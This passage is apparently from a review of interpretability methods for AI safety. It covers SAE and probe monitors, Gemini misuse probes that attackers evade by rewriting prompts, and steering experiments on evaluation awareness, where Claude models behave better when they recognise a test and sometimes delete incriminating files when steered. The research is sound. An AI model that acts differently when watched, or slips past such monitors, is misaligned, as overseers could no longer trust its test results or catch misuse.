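An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

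In another test, the researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the information the SAE discarded mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. AxBench and SAEBench's sparse probing test would probably miss a loss like this, because their test texts come from the same sources as their training texts.

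SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in their data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes. Removing such differences will also have helped the linear probe, and simpler methods might have found them too, as they did for Kantamneni and colleagues.

Smith and colleagues decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision, and they also cited negative results from other groups, including AxBench's on steering.

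Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disputed what the experiment shows. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed the activations might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a clear gap still counts against SAEs. He argued that either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAEs failed to find it, and that in both cases SAEs are less useful for a task that matters.

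Another participant pointed out that the labels reflected people's definition of harmful intent, which might differ slightly from the model's own concept. A detector that accurately tracked the model's concept would then lose points. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse, which would better test whether SAEs find the model's own representation. The DeepMind experiment is strong evidence only that linear probes were the better monitors for this task.

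### Probes as misuse monitors in Gemini

Google DeepMind has since put activation probes into use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that their findings informed the monitors now running in Gemini. These requests are difficult to detect because legitimate security work often looks like an attack. Probes are attractive because they read activations the model already computes, which adds very little computation.

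The main problem was prompt length, because the researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a written instruction to classify the prompts. The weighted error covers all the test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

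| Classifier | Long attack prompts missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean and the maximum have the same weaknesses here as in AxBench, and long prompts make them far worse. If 300 tokens out of 900,000 each score 10 points higher than usual, the mean rises by only 0.003. The maximum is unreliable because any one of the 900,000 tokens can score high by chance. The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

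A high AUROC on AxBench's short texts wouldn't have warned anyone that a probe would miss nearly every attack in a long prompt.

Kramár and colleagues describe their probes as comparable to the language models they tested, which is more accurate than their claim elsewhere that one probe outperforms them all. In their results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe. But the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so the two work well together. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combined error was lower than either had alone, although the error bars are wide.

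The monitors are unreliable against people who try to avoid them. The selected probe missed 42% of attack requests that another model had rewritten as part of an innocent-looking prompt, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their improvements don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

This kind of monitoring gives an operator some control without any steering. When the probe's score passes the threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of letting the model continue as usual. The probe's direction doesn't need to affect the output, so a low steering score doesn't count against using a probe this way.

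SAEs are also still used for monitoring. According to *Section 4b* of a third-party summary of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card, an automated pipeline checked samples of the model's training transcripts using SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

### Anthropic's early test on social bias

After the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic tested whether steering with SAE features could change more consequential behaviour. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports how steering with each of 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views affected the model's answers on multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

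Accuracy on the knowledge tests held up fairly well with steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Some features had the expected effect within the range. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

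Other effects were hard to predict from the labels. A feature active on discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The researchers ran every feature on every test, so the features partly served as controls for one another. The anti-abortion feature, a control in this comparison, increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

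Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably indicate what the feature will do. In a small additional test on the two political topics, prompts were about as sensitive and specific as feature steering. AxBench later compared steering with prompting on a much larger scale, but with concepts that were easier to define than bias.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

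Anthropic's more recent steering experiments instead test whether a model behaves better in a safety test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test. Researchers steer the model away from the idea that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could act badly, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of cases that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action (one that served its own ends or broke clear ethical limits). The researchers then steered against 14 vectors related to tests, fiction and simulation. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation.

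All 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random SAE features led to none, so the increase wasn't just a general effect of disturbing the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

The random features matched the ten chosen SAE features in length, but not the four vectors from paired prompts, whose lengths varied. Stronger steering could therefore explain some of the effect of those four. Anthropic also says steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without writing any of its usual ethical deliberation.

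The effect also depended on the scenario. Steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in a test of whether the model would sabotage research, but they stayed at zero in a test about financial crime.

The researchers also tested whether four of the SAE features predicted behaviour without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The features separated misaligned responses from the others only slightly better than chance. Steering showed that some of these directions can affect behaviour, but their activity without steering explained little of it. This is roughly the reverse of the hallucination study, where a perfect detector steered the model the wrong way.

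In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used better-matched controls. It built the random vectors in the same way as the four test vectors, but from pairs of sentences about irrelevant subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Only the test vector that contrasted testing with conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. Anthropic describes the increase as moderate, and the other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. The largest changes were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero.

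A strong internal signal can have only a weak effect on behaviour. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### What AxBench and SAEBench leave untested

Neither benchmark tests steering toward or away from a behaviour such as deception. AxBench's concepts are mostly topics and features of wording, which a judge can recognise in a single answer. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model had reason to believe, so a judge who sees only the request and the answer may not be able to tell.

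AxBench also scores only the ability to add a concept, whereas a safety application would usually try to remove a behaviour. SAEBench's unlearning test measures the removal of knowledge rather than a change in behaviour. The later suppression tests with RePS come closer, although they covered AxBench concepts and simple rules about form.

The models in these benchmarks are also small, with at most nine billion parameters. Anthropic's experiments use far more capable models, but their outcome measures are too different to place the results on AxBench's scale. The benchmarks use short, mostly cooperative requests, so their scores are weak evidence of how a method performs on long inputs, in conversations with many turns, or against users who are trying to defeat it.

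Finally, AxBench's scores would not reveal it if a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge also made the model more willing to flatter users.

### Tests of side effects

Several newer tests measure the side effects of steering. *SteeringSafety* (2025) applies steering methods to one safety-related property, such as refusal, hallucination or bias, and measures how much the others change, which it calls entanglement. Social behaviours and normative judgement changed the most, whichever property the researchers steered. The average change exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% on the other two models.

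The side effects depended on the target. Steering refusal had widespread effects, and reducing one type of bias sometimes made another worse. Successfully reducing hallucination usually had few side effects, but steering against one type of hallucination caused large swings in implicit bias and political views in two of the models. The political shifts went in opposite directions in different models, so a vector that seems safe in one model needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

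*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours, in settings that range from coding assistance to requests on the border of what is safe. For each behaviour, the researchers first find how strongly they can steer without degrading the text. They then measure how the other behaviours change as the steering strength rises, and put the results in a matrix:

Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of (change in behaviour j) / (change in the strength of steering toward i).

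The entries with i = j are the intended effects, and the rest are side effects. Suppose steering toward politeness has an Mᵢⱼ of 0.4 for politeness and 0.1 for flattery. Making the model 0.8 points more polite would then also make it 0.2 points more flattering.

With 67 behaviours, there are 67 × 66 = 4,422 possible side effects. If none were real and the researchers tested each at the 5% level, about 221 would still look significant, so they have to separate real effects from noise. They also choose prompts that give each behaviour a chance to appear, since excessive refusal, for example, can't show up in a conversation with nothing to refuse.

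A count of side effects doesn't distinguish harmless changes from those that defeat the purpose of steering. Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves related safeguards, and robustness means that those safeguards still work when the inputs change. Their main example is a steering vector that makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered model could pass a test of general knowledge and still be dangerous if it also stopped refusing harmful requests. AxBench's fluency score covers only part of general specificity and neither of the other two kinds.

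An intervention can also score well on average while working in the wrong way. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the models without fine-tuning, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. The aggregate measures did not reveal this. A result from a model without fine-tuning may therefore not carry over to the fine-tuned models that people mostly use.

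### Safety claims and experiments

Steering is arguably too weak to support claims that a model is safe. Its effects vary with the model, the scenario and the steering strength, and Anthropic's researchers chose the strengths for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error. A safety claim also needs a low upper bound on the failure rate, which small tests can't provide. If a steered model behaves well in all of 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. A model with that failure rate would pass all 100 trials roughly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

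An experiment only needs an effect clearly larger than that of suitable controls, so it doesn't have to meet this standard. Steering against evaluation awareness met that requirement for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least for the SAE features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites this work as a case where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. He uses it to argue that interpretability researchers should choose checkable tasks with a clear connection to safety.

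Prompting is a poor substitute for steering in this case. Researchers could tell the model that it isn't being tested, but the model might not treat that as true, and the statement could itself make a test seem more likely. Steering avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a statement in the prompt. An operator may prefer steering for a similar reason when users try to override written instructions, as in the RePS suppression tests, but would still have to test the vector for side effects.

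Steering experiments are also better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If steering against evaluation awareness makes a model misbehave more than matched controls do, its good behaviour in tests is in doubt, but if nothing changes, the vector may have failed to remove the awareness. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Opus 4.6's blackmail test using an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. With steering, the model almost never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of that awareness in a fairly large share of the transcripts. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.
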